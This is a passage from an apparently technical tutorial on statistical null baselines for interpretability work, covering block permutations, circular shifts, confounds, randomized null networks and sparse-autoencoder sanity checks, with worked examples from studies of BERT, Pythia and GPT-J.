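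| 0.3 | 529 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 197 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.4 |

Permuting single tokens removes the correlation from the target, so the measured chance level is 0.002 in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, a formula with an R² of 0.05 would score about twenty times that baseline, even though chance alone would typically produce a higher R².

The researcher has to hold out whole documents, because held-out tokens from the same documents don't reveal the problem. An expression that matches the 50 document averages by chance also matches the held-out tokens in those documents, so its held-out R² is about 0.1 too.

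The formula multiplies the two correlations, so correlation on only one side doesn't reduce the effective n. For example, if the predictions vary independently from token to token, the effective n stays at 10,000 and permuting single tokens is fine.

The loss of independent observations can be just as large in real data. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) studied 89,931 quarterly records from 2,901 US companies. They calculated that the records were equivalent to between 3,645 and 58,452 independent observations, depending on how persistent the financial item was.

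### Permuting within groups

One solution is to use only permutations that preserve the dependence among data points. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, divide the data into blocks, then permute either the data points within each block or the whole blocks.

A within-group permutation shuffles targets only among data points that share some property, such as token identity. Each occurrence of "bank" then gets the activation from some occurrence of "bank". This shuffle keeps everything that token identity explains and destroys what depends on context, so beating this baseline shows that the formula predicts some effect of context. The baseline can be very high. If token identity explains 70% of a neuron's variance and the inputs reveal the token, the search may reach an R² of 0.7 on shuffled data. If the formula reaches 0.8 on the real data, only the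 difference of 0.1 is evidence that it predicts an effect of context.

Similarly, shuffling only within groups that share a position keeps any trend along the text and destroys other patterns, so a formula that beats this baseline does more than track position.

Groups need enough members because a random shuffle leaves, on average, one member of each group in place, whatever the group's size. Suppose activations are shuffled among occurrences of the same word. If 10,000 tokens include 2,500 different words, about 2,500 tokens keep their own activation, so a quarter of the null data is real. This raises the null fit and can hide a true relation. Using only words that occur at least 20 times keeps the average share at or below 5%.

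### Moving whole documents

A block permutation of text pairs each document's inputs with the complete series of activations from another document. Neighbouring activations stay together, so the series keeps its internal correlation. Activations also keep their positions, so token 17 is paired with the activation from another document's token 17, and trends with position survive. The shuffle destroys every other link between a document's inputs and its activations. If the formula beats this baseline, that shows an association that neither position nor correlation within documents can explain, so block permutation is a better default for text than permuting tokens.

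A formula can still beat the baseline because of differences between whole documents. If half of the documents are computer code, and both the inputs and the neuron respond to code, the formula will beat the baseline without predicting anything about individual tokens.

The documents must be comparable. Winkler and colleagues allow two blocks to swap only if they have the same size and internal covariance, so a researcher should at least cut all documents to the same length. Blocks can also contain smaller blocks. For example, chapters can swap within a book, and whole books can swap with each other, but a chapter shouldn't move to a different book.

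Moving whole blocks matters most when an input is constant within each document, such as the document's length or language. *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) simulated this case for PERMANOVA, a permutation test for differences between groups. The standard test produced too many false positives for a variable that was constant within blocks, while permuting between blocks gave correct p-values. Permuting such an input within documents would change nothing.

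Shuffling only whole documents can reduce statistical power. Five documents have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value cannot be below 1/120. Fifty documents have more orders than anyone could test, but Winkler and colleagues warn that restrictions on shuffling can still make real effects harder to detect.

Shuffling in blocks sometimes makes little difference. *Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020) tested for an association between armed conflict and forest loss in Colombia. When the test permuted squares of 100 by 100 kilometres, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.008, which did not affect the conclusion.

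### Circular shifts

A circular shift moves the activations along the text by some number of tokens, wrapping those at the end around to the beginning. This preserves their order, and so the correlation between neighbouring activations, except at the join. Each document's activations also stay with that document's inputs, so the shift destroys only their exact alignment. If the formula does better on the real data than on the shifted data, this shows that the activation at a token is more closely related to the inputs at that token than to inputs elsewhere in the same text.

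For a series of length L, *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) calculates the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shifts that fit at least as well as the real alignment) / L

The smallest possible value is 1/L. The test is valid only if shifting leaves the distribution unchanged under the null hypothesis. This normally requires a stationary series, one whose statistical properties are the same throughout. The activations in *Priors in Time* were not stationary. In that case, a shift pairs activations from late in the text with inputs from early in it, which removes any trend with position from the baseline and makes the baseline too easy to beat.

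Harris (2020, *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*) avoids the join by sliding one series past a central segment of the other, by up to N steps in each direction. Only the sliding series has to be stationary. He proves that if the two series are unrelated, the real alignment ranks among the top m of the 2N + 1 fits with probability at most m/(N + 1). The more obvious value, m/(2N + 1), can be too low by almost a factor of two when N is small. For a p-value of 0.05, N must be 19, and the real alignment must fit better than all 38 shifted ones.

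In 1,000 simulated pairs of unrelated series, each 300 steps long and autocorrelated, a standard test that ignores autocorrelation usually reported an association. Harris's test reported one in only 10 pairs. When the series were related, Harris's test detected the relationship in 869 of 1,000 simulations.

Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compared shuffling methods using brain recordings from 121 listeners. They reconstructed a story's loudness curve from the recordings and correlated it with the real curve in five-second windows. Permuting single samples gave by far the narrowest range of null correlations, because the reconstruction was smooth and the shuffled curve was jagged. A range that narrow makes ordinary fits look significant.

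Circular shifts had a different fault. Moving a slow curve by a fraction of a second barely changes it, so some of the null correlations were high and their average was not zero. Geirnaert and colleagues calculate that 100 independent shifts would need a window of at least 4.25 minutes. They instead paired each reconstruction with a real segment from another part of the recording, which is much like moving whole documents. They think no method is best for every purpose, because each tests a different null hypothesis, but that the null correlations should always average zero. This check is useful for shuffles meant to remove all association, but it doesn't apply to a shuffle that deliberately keeps an effect such as token identity.

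They trained their models on the real pairing and changed only the test data. The same shortcut works for a finished formula, by keeping it fixed and permuting its predictions against the held-out targets in whole-document blocks. This takes seconds, and it is a fair test of association if the held-out data was not used to choose the formula. Measuring how well the search fits data with no relation in it requires running a new search on shuffled data.

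### The same result against eight baselines

Jonnalagedda and colleagues measured how much the choice of shuffle changes a result. Their data cover 71 types of corporate action, such as taking on debt, and 11 items from financial statements. Experts had labelled 222 action-item pairs as direct effects and 429 as not direct. The researchers scored each pair by how clearly the item changed after the action. Their fit statistic is the probability that a direct pair scores higher than a not-direct pair with the same action. The observed value was 0.658, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

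They then built eight null baselines, with 400 runs each:

| Null baseline | Average | Excess of the observed 0.658 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels permuted within each action | 0.501 | 0.157 |
| Whole action histories moved between companies | 0.501 | 0.157 |
| Actions shifted in time within each company, by at least five quarters | 0.538 | 0.120 |
| Highest of the time-shift baselines | 0.556 | 0.102 |

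The other four baselines, which include a permutation of single company-quarters, averaged 0.514, 0.527, 0.531 and 0.549. No run of any baseline reached 0.658, so the relation beats chance whichever baseline is used. But the measured excess is about 1.5 times as large with the most lenient baseline as with the strictest.

The two shuffles give different results because companies that take a given action differ from those that don't, regardless of date. Shifting histories in time keeps these differences in the baseline, but moving histories between companies removes them, which makes the formula look better by comparison. Likewise, when documents differ in type, moving whole documents is a more lenient test than shifting text within them.

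A shift also has to be long enough. The test looked for changes up to four quarters after an action, so shifting every action by one quarter left most of the real effect in place, with values of 0.627 and 0.675 for the two directions. Shifts of five to eight quarters lowered the values to between 0.480 and 0.507. Jonnalagedda and colleagues therefore used the restricted shift, which gave an excess of 0.120, as their main reference.

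### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, used a shuffle to test a formula for how language models store numbers. They gave three models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1-8B, sums a + b with both numbers between 0 and 99. The target was the residual stream at the token for a, which is the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Their formula is

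h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T_k), sin(2πa/T_k)]

where C is a matrix of fitted coefficients and the periods T are 2, 5, 10 and 100. With one period, this describes a helix: the activation goes round a circle as a increases, while the first term carries it along a straight line. With four periods there are four circles and one shared line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark chose this form by hand, without an equation search. A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations for 360 numbers had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100 because that component was large and people write numbers in base 10. The peak at 2 disappeared when they used 361 numbers. They describe the Fourier analysis as preliminary. To fit C, they reduced the activations to 100 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA) and used linear regression.

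They judged the fit by its effect on the model's answers, using a method called activation patching. They ran the model on a sum a′ + b, replaced the activation at the first number with the formula's value for a different number a, and measured how much the model's score for the answer a + b increased, averaged over 100 pairs of prompts. R² would have been a poor measure here. A straight line through GPT-J's number activations, reduced to 50 dimensions, has an R² of 0.997, but adding numbers along that line gives the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

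The main comparison was with PCA. The helix has nine terms when it uses four periods, so PCA keeps the nine components of the real activation that vary most across numbers. This baseline is demanding because it uses the model's actual activation for a. Other baselines were the circles without the line, and a polynomial in a. The table gives the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J.

| Task | Helix | PCA | Circles | Polynomial | Real activation |
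|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.13 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 7.45 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 7.86 |
| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| solve x − a = 0 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 6.70 |

The helix beats PCA at addition, subtraction and telling odd from even, and loses on the other three tasks. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that models use the helix for addition, but that number activations may have structure the formula misses.

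Two controls check for overfitting. The first fitted the helix to 80% of the values of a and patched with the other 20%. The helix and the circles still beat PCA. The second shuffled the values of a before fitting, so that each activation was paired with the wrong number. The helix fitted to the shuffled data had no causal effect.

The randomized order rules out the explanation that nine terms are flexible enough to reproduce any 100 activations. This was never very likely, because the sine with period 2 is zero at every whole number, and the other eight terms would explain only about 8% of the variance in 100 unrelated points. Almost any formula with so few terms would lose its effect in a random order, including the polynomial, which is clearly a worse description of the activations. So the control shows that the activations depend on a in some orderly way, but the evidence for a helix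 has to come from the comparison with the other fits.

The control also cannot distinguish a helix from smoothness. Nearby numbers have similar activations in GPT-J, and a random order destroys this similarity as well as any helix. Smoothness alone could explain much of the line and the period of 100, but it poorly explains the peaks at 2, 5 and 10 because smooth curves vary little at short periods.

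A more selective shuffle would permute numbers only among those with the same last digit. This keeps the periods 2, 5 and 10 exactly but destroys the line and the period of 100, so it would show how much of the causal effect depends on each part. A circular shift would not test the circles, because all four periods divide 100. Shifting the 100 numbers by any amount only rotates the circles and leaves their fit unchanged. Testing whether training produced the relation requires a null network rather than a shuffle.

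### Factors on both sides of the formula

Every shuffle described so far can fail when the inputs and the target contain a common factor. For example, the overall size of the activations (their norm) varies from token to token. If two activations x and y are both proportional to this size s, then x = s·u and y = s·v, and they rise and fall together even if u and v are unrelated. When u and v vary equally and are independent of s,

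correlation of log x and log y = Var(log s) / (Var(log s) + Var(log u))

If s accounts for half of the variance in both x and y, their correlation is 0.5 and R² is 0.25. Permuting the target among 10,000 independent tokens gives a chance level of about 0.002, because the shuffle removes the correlation due to s as well as any other relationship between x and y. The formula y = c·x therefore has an R² more than 100 times the baseline, but this shows only that x and y came from the same token.

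Position in the text can make two activations predict each other if both drift along a document. Shared normalization can have the same effect, because two unrelated quantities become correlated when a network divides them by the same number. The problem also occurs outside neural networks, and a later section describes a case in which researchers applied equation search to gamma-ray bursts.

Restricted shuffles help with a known factor that has the same value for many tokens, such as position. The norm differs for every token, so only the permutation that moves nothing keeps it exactly in place on both sides. Shuffling within groups of tokens with similar norms is a rough substitute.

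The better remedy is to remove the factor from both sides before running the search, as follows:

1. List everything that enters both the inputs and the target by construction.
2. On the search data, predict the target from these factors and subtract the prediction. Do the same for each input. If a factor multiplies the others, take logarithms first.
3. Apply the same fitted predictions to the held-out data.
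4. Run the real search and the shuffled searches on what remains.

*Correcting Confounding via Random Selection of Background Variables* (2022) likewise notes that a permutation test must account for or remove such common causes. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) regresses the control variables out of both series, then applies circular shifts of at least 30 steps. In one application this gave a p-value of 0.0175, while shifting the raw series gave one about a third as large. Removing a common cause from the target alone is risky with an equation search, because the search can still find it in the inputs and use it to fit any trace left in the target.

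Another option is to leave the factor in the data and preserve its effect in the baseline. The Freedman–Lane procedure, one of the strategies for unwanted variables in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, predicts the target from the factor, permutes only the residuals and adds the prediction back. The shuffled target then depends on the factor as the real one does, so to beat the baseline a formula has to fit better than the factor alone would allow.

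Both approaches have limits. A linear regression removes only a linear effect, and nobody can remove a factor they haven't thought of. If the network uses the norm in its computation, removing it may destroy the relation the researcher was looking for.

A researcher can also measure how well the factor predicts on its own. Jonnalagedda and colleagues scored each pair using only how often experts had called the same financial item a direct effect of other actions. This score used no company data and reached 0.860, compared with 0.658 for their actual test. When they ranked pairs only against others with the same item, which removes this advantage, the test's value fell to 0.564.

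## Building a random network to compare against

Shuffled-data baselines cannot show whether training produced a relation, because an untrained network's activations also depend on its inputs. Testing this requires a random network for comparison, which can be built in several ways.

### Kinds of null network

A transformer looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks, each with its own weights. A researcher can randomize all of the embeddings and weights or only some of them, and the choice determines what the comparison tests.

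| Construction | What survives from the trained network | What a better fit on the trained network suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New random values for all weights | Architecture | Training contributed to the relation |
| Random blocks, trained embeddings | Architecture and embeddings | The trained blocks contributed |
| One block re-initialized | All other blocks | That block's learned weights contributed |
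| Weights permuted within each layer | The set of weight values in each layer | The arrangement of the weights matters |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | All the information in the layer | The relation belongs to single neurons |
| Early checkpoint | Everything learned up to that point | Later training contributed |

Replacing all the weights with random ones is the broadest test. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares small language models with recordings of human brains, uses untrained models to measure how much the architecture, tokenizer and fitted readout predict on their own. It calls them a matched reference, not a permutation null. The distinction matters for formulas too, because a random network may contain a real relation that training did not create, whereas shuffling removes the relation from the data.

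For a single block, *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) distinguishes re-initializing a layer, which returns it to the values it had before training, from re-randomizing it, which draws new values from the same distribution. Only re-randomizing can produce many independent null networks. Both methods give later blocks inputs unlike those they received in training, so a poor fit several blocks downstream may only be due to this change in inputs. It is safer to take the target from the randomized block or directly after it.

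Permuting the weights within a layer keeps every value, including unusually large ones, but destroys their arrangement. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) tested how much the arrangement matters by permuting the weights of partly trained image networks and then continuing the training. The networks ended up no better than networks trained from the original initialization, whether the permuted weights came from step 500 or step 2,000.

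A layer can still show effects of training after its weights are permuted. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) permutes all the entries of a trained weight matrix and compares its spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes large matrices of independent random numbers. According to *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), an eigenvalue can remain outside the range of that law after the permutation if a few weights are large enough. Permuted weights may therefore give a different baseline than newly drawn random weights when testing a formula about a layer's spectrum.

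Reordering a layer's hidden neurons together with their incoming and outgoing weights does not produce a null network, because the network still computes the same function. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) confirmed this numerically, with outputs that differed by less than 0.00001 on 4,096 random inputs. Only the order of the activations changes, so an equation search could find all the same formulas.

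#### Rotations and checkpoints

A researcher rotates a layer by multiplying its activations by a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves lengths and angles but makes each new coordinate a mixture of all the neurons. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) did this to 256 units in one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. The overall level of interpretability fell significantly. It would not have changed if nearly every direction in the layer were interpretable, so the drop suggests that training had aligned concepts with single units.

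This result depends on the layer. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) found no drop under rotation in two networks that had no activation function at the rotated layer. An activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. A transformer's residual stream has no activation function of its own, so rotating it may make little difference to the fit.

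With equation search, the rotation baseline is a search on random projections of the same layer. A single ReLU neuron is a short expression in terms of its inputs, while a random mixture of 256 such neurons is a very long one. Formulas would therefore fit single neurons better than random projections even in an untrained network, a complication the image studies did not face. To credit training with the difference, a researcher should also rotate an untrained network.

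Early checkpoints are useful for finding when a relation appeared, but they contain learned structure. In the permutation experiment above, the weights already had a useful arrangement after 500 steps.

### Initialization scale

The size of the random weights can change the baseline as much as how the random network is built. In a plain ReLU network without bias terms, doubling all the weights multiplies the activations by a constant, which leaves R² unchanged, but most other networks are more sensitive to weight size.

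Take a neuron that computes tanh(z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs with a normal distribution around zero. If the weights are small, z stays near zero, where tanh is almost a straight line. With large weights, the neuron is nearly always close to −1 or +1. The R² of the formula c·z is

R² = s²m² / (1 − m), where m is the average of 1 − tanh²(z)

and s is the standard deviation of z. This gives more than 0.999 for s = 0.1, about 0.93 for s = 1 and 0.73 for s = 5. So a researcher who initializes the null network with very small weights will find that simple linear formulas fit it almost perfectly, and may wrongly conclude that the trained network is no more lawful than a random one. Very large weights would produce the opposite error. Attention is sensitive to scale as well, since small weights make each token attend almost equally to all the tokens it can see.

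There are two sensible ways to set the random network's weights. One is to use the initialization that the network's developers used, which may differ from the software's default. *Same Fix, Different Weights* built untrained networks with the default of PyTorch, a common programming library, and in one experiment also with the initialization used in training. The other way is to draw new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. If the two baselines give different results, part of the difference between the trained and untrained networks comes from the scale of their weights.

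*The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) used only one scale for its random weights, which leaves room for doubt. It redrew the weights of four models that process images and text, using a standard deviation of 0.02 throughout. On noise inputs, the trained models had alignment scores between 0.745 and 0.987, out of a maximum of 1, while the random ones scored between 0.615 and 0.736. The paper concludes that the high scores come from the trained weights. But in one model the score only fell from 0.745 to 0.669, and another scale might have closed that gap or widened it.

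### Inputs, checks and the number of random networks

The trained and null networks should receive the same inputs in the same order, with the same split into search and held-out data. Selecting inputs on which the trained neuron fires strongly makes the comparison unfair, because a null neuron fires on other inputs. It is better to fix the inputs before looking at any activations. Some formulas also take activations as inputs, for example to predict a neuron from those in the previous layer. When such a formula is tested on the null network, those activations have to come from the null network too.

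Trained weights are easy to load by accident or leave partly in place. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) checked for this in two networks that process recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one, every audited part of the encoder differed from the trained version. Another check is to run the network on its original task. In *The Alignment Illusion*, the randomized models answered between 11.6% and 24.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

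A researcher needs more null networks when their scores vary more. On one EEG task, three random encoders scored 0.691, 0.696 and 0.687, against 0.793 for the trained one, so more draws would hardly have changed the conclusion. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a much less stable control, made by disabling randomly chosen attention heads (parts of a block that move information between tokens) in the model Pythia 1B. The control gave 36.05% with the seed used throughout the paper, but eight other seeds gave an average of 8.02% and a maximum of 28.30%. That experiment randomized the choice of heads, not the weights, but a single null network could also give an unrepresentative baseline.

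*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used 100 null networks per experiment and notes that 20 are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Testing more neurons in one null network is no substitute for testing more networks, because its neurons all depend on the same random draw in the layers below. Neuron 412 of a random network doesn't correspond to neuron 412 of the trained one, so there is no reason to compare those two in particular. If the researcher reported the best formula among 500 neurons, the fair comparison is the best among 500 neurons in each null network.

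The comparison should also allow for random networks that score higher than trained ones. In another comparison from the EEG study, the random encoders scored about 0.67 and the trained ones about 0.57. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) matched the neurons of one network with those of another and found a closer match between two random networks than between two trained ones, except in the narrowest networks.

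### Three experiments with BERT and Pythia

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested three claims about language models against null networks. All three experiments used probes, simple models that predict a property of a text from a network's activations.

The first concerned sentiment. The researchers passed 1,000 film reviews from the IMDb website through BERT, a language model from 2018, and averaged each layer's activations over the text. For each layer they trained a linear probe to tell positive from negative reviews and measured its accuracy by ten-fold cross-validation. They then repeated this with 100 randomly re-initialized versions of BERT.

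Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the re-initialized models. Even after random layers, an averaged activation still reflects which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are a good guide to sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The effect size relative to the random models rose towards the later layers, and with 1,000 reviews an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so a small gain could go undetected.

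The second experiment used probes to identify each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier work had found, and only those layers did significantly better than the 100 random models. The gain over the random models was much smaller than the gain over always guessing the most common category. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack this information, since much of it is already in the token embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The quantity of interest is how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random ones.

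In the third experiment, the researchers used the small language model Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each name and fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalizes large coefficients. This time the 100 null networks kept the trained embeddings but had random blocks.

The name embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after all the random blocks. The trained model's final layers exceeded that by about 25 standard deviations of the null results.

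A gap of 25 standard deviations can still be a small difference in R², because the null networks differed little from one another. The paper says the trained layers improve only slightly on the random baseline. It also concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain, but a comparison with random blocks alone can't establish this. Random blocks lose some of the information in the embeddings, so trained blocks could beat them just by preserving it. The trained blocks' R² must also exceed 0.45 to show that they added something.

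### From probes to searched formulas

A probe usually uses activations to predict a label that is the same for every network, such as the sentiment of a review. An equation search usually predicts a neuron's activation from properties of the input, so the values it has to predict, and their distribution, change with each random network. If the trained neuron is zero on 99% of inputs and the random neurons are active on half of them, their R² values will differ partly for that reason, so the researcher should report the activation distributions too.

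The size of the null baseline can also differ between probes and formulas. A probe on BERT combines 768 activations with fitted coefficients, while a searched formula may have five inputs. Near the input, the null baseline can be much higher for a formula than for a probe, because a random neuron there may exactly equal a short expression. Fitting 100 probes takes little time, but 100 full equation searches may take too long. In that case, 20 searches are a reasonable compromise if the gap between the trained and random networks is wide.

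The choice of null network does carry over. If the target could depend on token identity, the null networks should keep the trained embeddings.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) comes closer to an equation search, because it repeats a whole search on random networks. The search looks for small groups of activation dimensions that detect a given feature of the text. In the trained models, the average detection score was between 0.763 and 0.844, where 0.5 is chance. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, it was about 0.6, and none of 175 features reached the threshold of 0.75. A random Mistral 7B averaged 0.679, and 11 features reached the threshold. The random networks therefore kept between 36% and 52% of the trained models' excess over chance. The paper attributes this to similarities between embeddings that pass through the random layers. It used one random version of each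 model, so it is unclear whether 11 is a typical count.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

The most detailed comparison of different null networks concerns sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to reconstruct the activations of a larger one. An autoencoder builds each activation vector from only a few of its many learned directions, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as legal language.

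Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they compared five versions:

- The trained model.
- A model with all weights redrawn from a normal distribution, using the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.
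- The same, but with the trained embeddings and output weights kept.
- The model's actual weights before training, which the developers of Pythia had published.
- A control with trained weights in which each token received a new random vector in place of its embedding every time it occurred.

They measured interpretability automatically. For each autoencoder, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents, basing each explanation on the texts that activated that latent most. A model then read each explanation and judged whether marked words in other texts had activated the latent.

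In many settings, this score was about as high for the random models as for the trained one. The gap narrowed as model size increased. Cosine similarity and explained variance, which measure how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations, also did not clearly separate trained from random models. Only the control had interpretability close to chance. If Heap and colleagues had compared the trained models only with the control, the scores would have looked like strong evidence for learned features. But the control is very easy to beat because it removes all consistent information about the words.

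The redrawn models resembled the trained model more closely than the models before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserved the size of the trained weights, and weight size can change a great deal during training. If so, a researcher who uses only the published initial weights as a baseline could mistake a difference in scale for a learned relation.

One measure did separate them. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share pₜ of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t, using the texts that activated it most, and then the entropy

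H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

A latent that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. It tended to be lower in the random models, where many latents responded to one word, such as "small" or "tasks". The control's latents had high entropy, but their explanations fit poorly. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their explanations.

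Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and they used several random seeds only for the smallest model. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Their results suggest testing a formula with a fit statistic that depends on what the blocks are supposed to have learned. For example, R² is a poor choice for testing whether a neuron combines information across tokens if the formula could get most of its accuracy from the current token.

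*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder but not the language model. On interpretability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. On a test of editing the model's factual answers, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The closest results mostly came from a version in which the latents' directions could still move, provided each kept a cosine similarity above 0.8 with its random starting direction. This allows a change of up to 37 degrees, so the version was far from random. With fixed random directions, reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

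This baseline tests whether the autoencoder learned anything, not whether the language model did. The equivalent for a formula is to draw random expressions of the same complexity, fit their constants to the trained network, and see how much worse they do than the formula you found. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) has since applied a random-direction check to its own autoencoder, matching the number of latents and the sparsity, but it drew only one random set.

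### When a null network cannot test the claim

A null network can only test a claim about properties that the randomization changes. Suppose a researcher finds a formula that relates a layer's largest weight to the variance of its weights. Permuting the weights within the layer changes neither quantity, so the permuted network gives the same data points and the same R². The difference in R² from the baseline is therefore zero whether or not training produced the relation. Drawing new random weights would change both quantities and could test the claim.

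Rotations have the same weakness. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) notes that measures which ignore rotation give no information about the choice of axes. A ridge regression gives the same predictions on rotated activations as on the originals, unless you rescale the coordinates before fitting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends rotating the residual stream as a null that takes little compute, but this would have left R² unchanged in the paper's own place-name experiment.

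Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, worked out this problem for one particular permutation. They were studying language models that predict what a small network will output after reading its weights. Such a model might carry out the network's computation, or it might rely on summaries of the weights, such as their overall size, that happen to go with certain outputs. To separate these possibilities, Kumar and Najan permuted the columns of the network's last weight matrix W:

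before: output = W φ(g(x)) + b

after: output = W P φ(g(x)) + b

Here g(x) stands for the earlier layers, φ is the activation function and P is a permutation matrix. Since P Pᵀ is the identity, (WP)(WP)ᵀ = WWᵀ, so WP has the same singular values as W. It also has the same overall size and the same entries in a different order, but its outputs can be very different. For example, with activations of 1, 4 and 2, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 give an output of −1, while the same weights reordered as 0.5, 2 and −1 give 6.5. The sum of the squared weights is 5.25 in both cases.

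A method that uses only the unchanged summaries has to give the same answer for both networks, while one that follows the computation should notice the change. But Kumar and Najan argue that the comparison is informative only under certain conditions. Apart from a requirement to know exactly which language model gave the answers, they are:

1. The unchanged summaries already predict the target on the original networks. Kumar and Najan required an error at least 10% below that of a constant guess.
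2. The permutation changes the target in most of the networks.
3. The change is specific to that permutation, so another random permutation would not have nearly the same effect.

None of the existing sets of networks tested met all the conditions. The closest was a set of 60 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. A regression on the norms, quantiles and singular values of the weights predicted each classifier's accuracy with an error 39% lower than that of a constant guess, so the first condition held, at least for types of network it had been fitted on. The permutation changed accuracy by at least half a percentage point in 49 of the 60 classifiers. However, swapping two random columns had almost the same effect, with a correlation of 0.975. When the target was changed to the predicted class of each image, the effect became specific to the permutation,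 but the weight summaries no longer predicted the target.

The first two conditions also apply to formulas. The permutation can't test a formula if it changes neither the inputs nor the target, but it is a severe test if it changes only the target. For example, the regression on CIFAR-10 classifiers would predict the same accuracy after the permutation, although the true accuracy would usually have changed. That would show that the relation holds only among networks whose layers fit together, and that the summaries alone do not determine accuracy.

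Randomizing a network can also change more than the researcher intended, as *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) points out for networks that copy a brain's wiring. Many studies rewire the connections at random and attribute any loss of performance to the change in wiring, but rewiring also changes which connections carry the large weights. A second control can address this by keeping the original wiring and placing the weights by the null model's rule. Similarly, a researcher testing a formula who suspects that only the scale of the weights matters could rescale the trained weights without rearranging them.

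Kumar and Najan also built small networks in which all the conditions held, to check their test much as planting a formula checks an equation search. They gave each network a simple rule that a reader could apply using only unchanged summaries and the earlier layers. A program that followed this rule was right on 94.8% of the original inputs, nearly as often as one that ran the network. On inputs where the permutation changed the answer, the rule-following program gave the new answer only 5.7% of the time, while the program that ran the network always did. Their first attempt had failed because they had set the pass mark too high, so they wrote a new criterion and tested it on newly generated networks, which avoided adjusting the threshold to data they had already seen.

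## Formulas that random networks already obey

A short formula can fit a null network very well, because the network preserves structure already present in its inputs and many architectures compute simple functions even before training.

A short expression describes a ReLU neuron with random weights exactly, and cruder formulas also fit it well. If the neuron has no offset and the weighted sum of its inputs, z, has a normal distribution around zero, a straight line in z fits the activation with an R² of 0.73, and a quadratic fits it with an R² of 0.97.

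### Simple functions before training

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured how complex the functions of untrained networks are. They drew random weights for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer. They then computed each network's output at every point of a regular grid, usually with two inputs, and measured complexity in three ways:

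- Fourier frequency: they broke the function into waves and averaged the frequencies, giving stronger waves more weight.
- Polynomial order: they did the same with polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.
- Compressibility: they compressed the list of outputs and recorded the size of the dictionary that the algorithm built.

The three measures largely agreed. Nearly all random ReLU networks had low complexity, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Close relatives of ReLU, such as GELU, behaved similarly, though their complexity rose slightly in deeper networks or with larger weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. Gating, which multiplies one set of activations by another, raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

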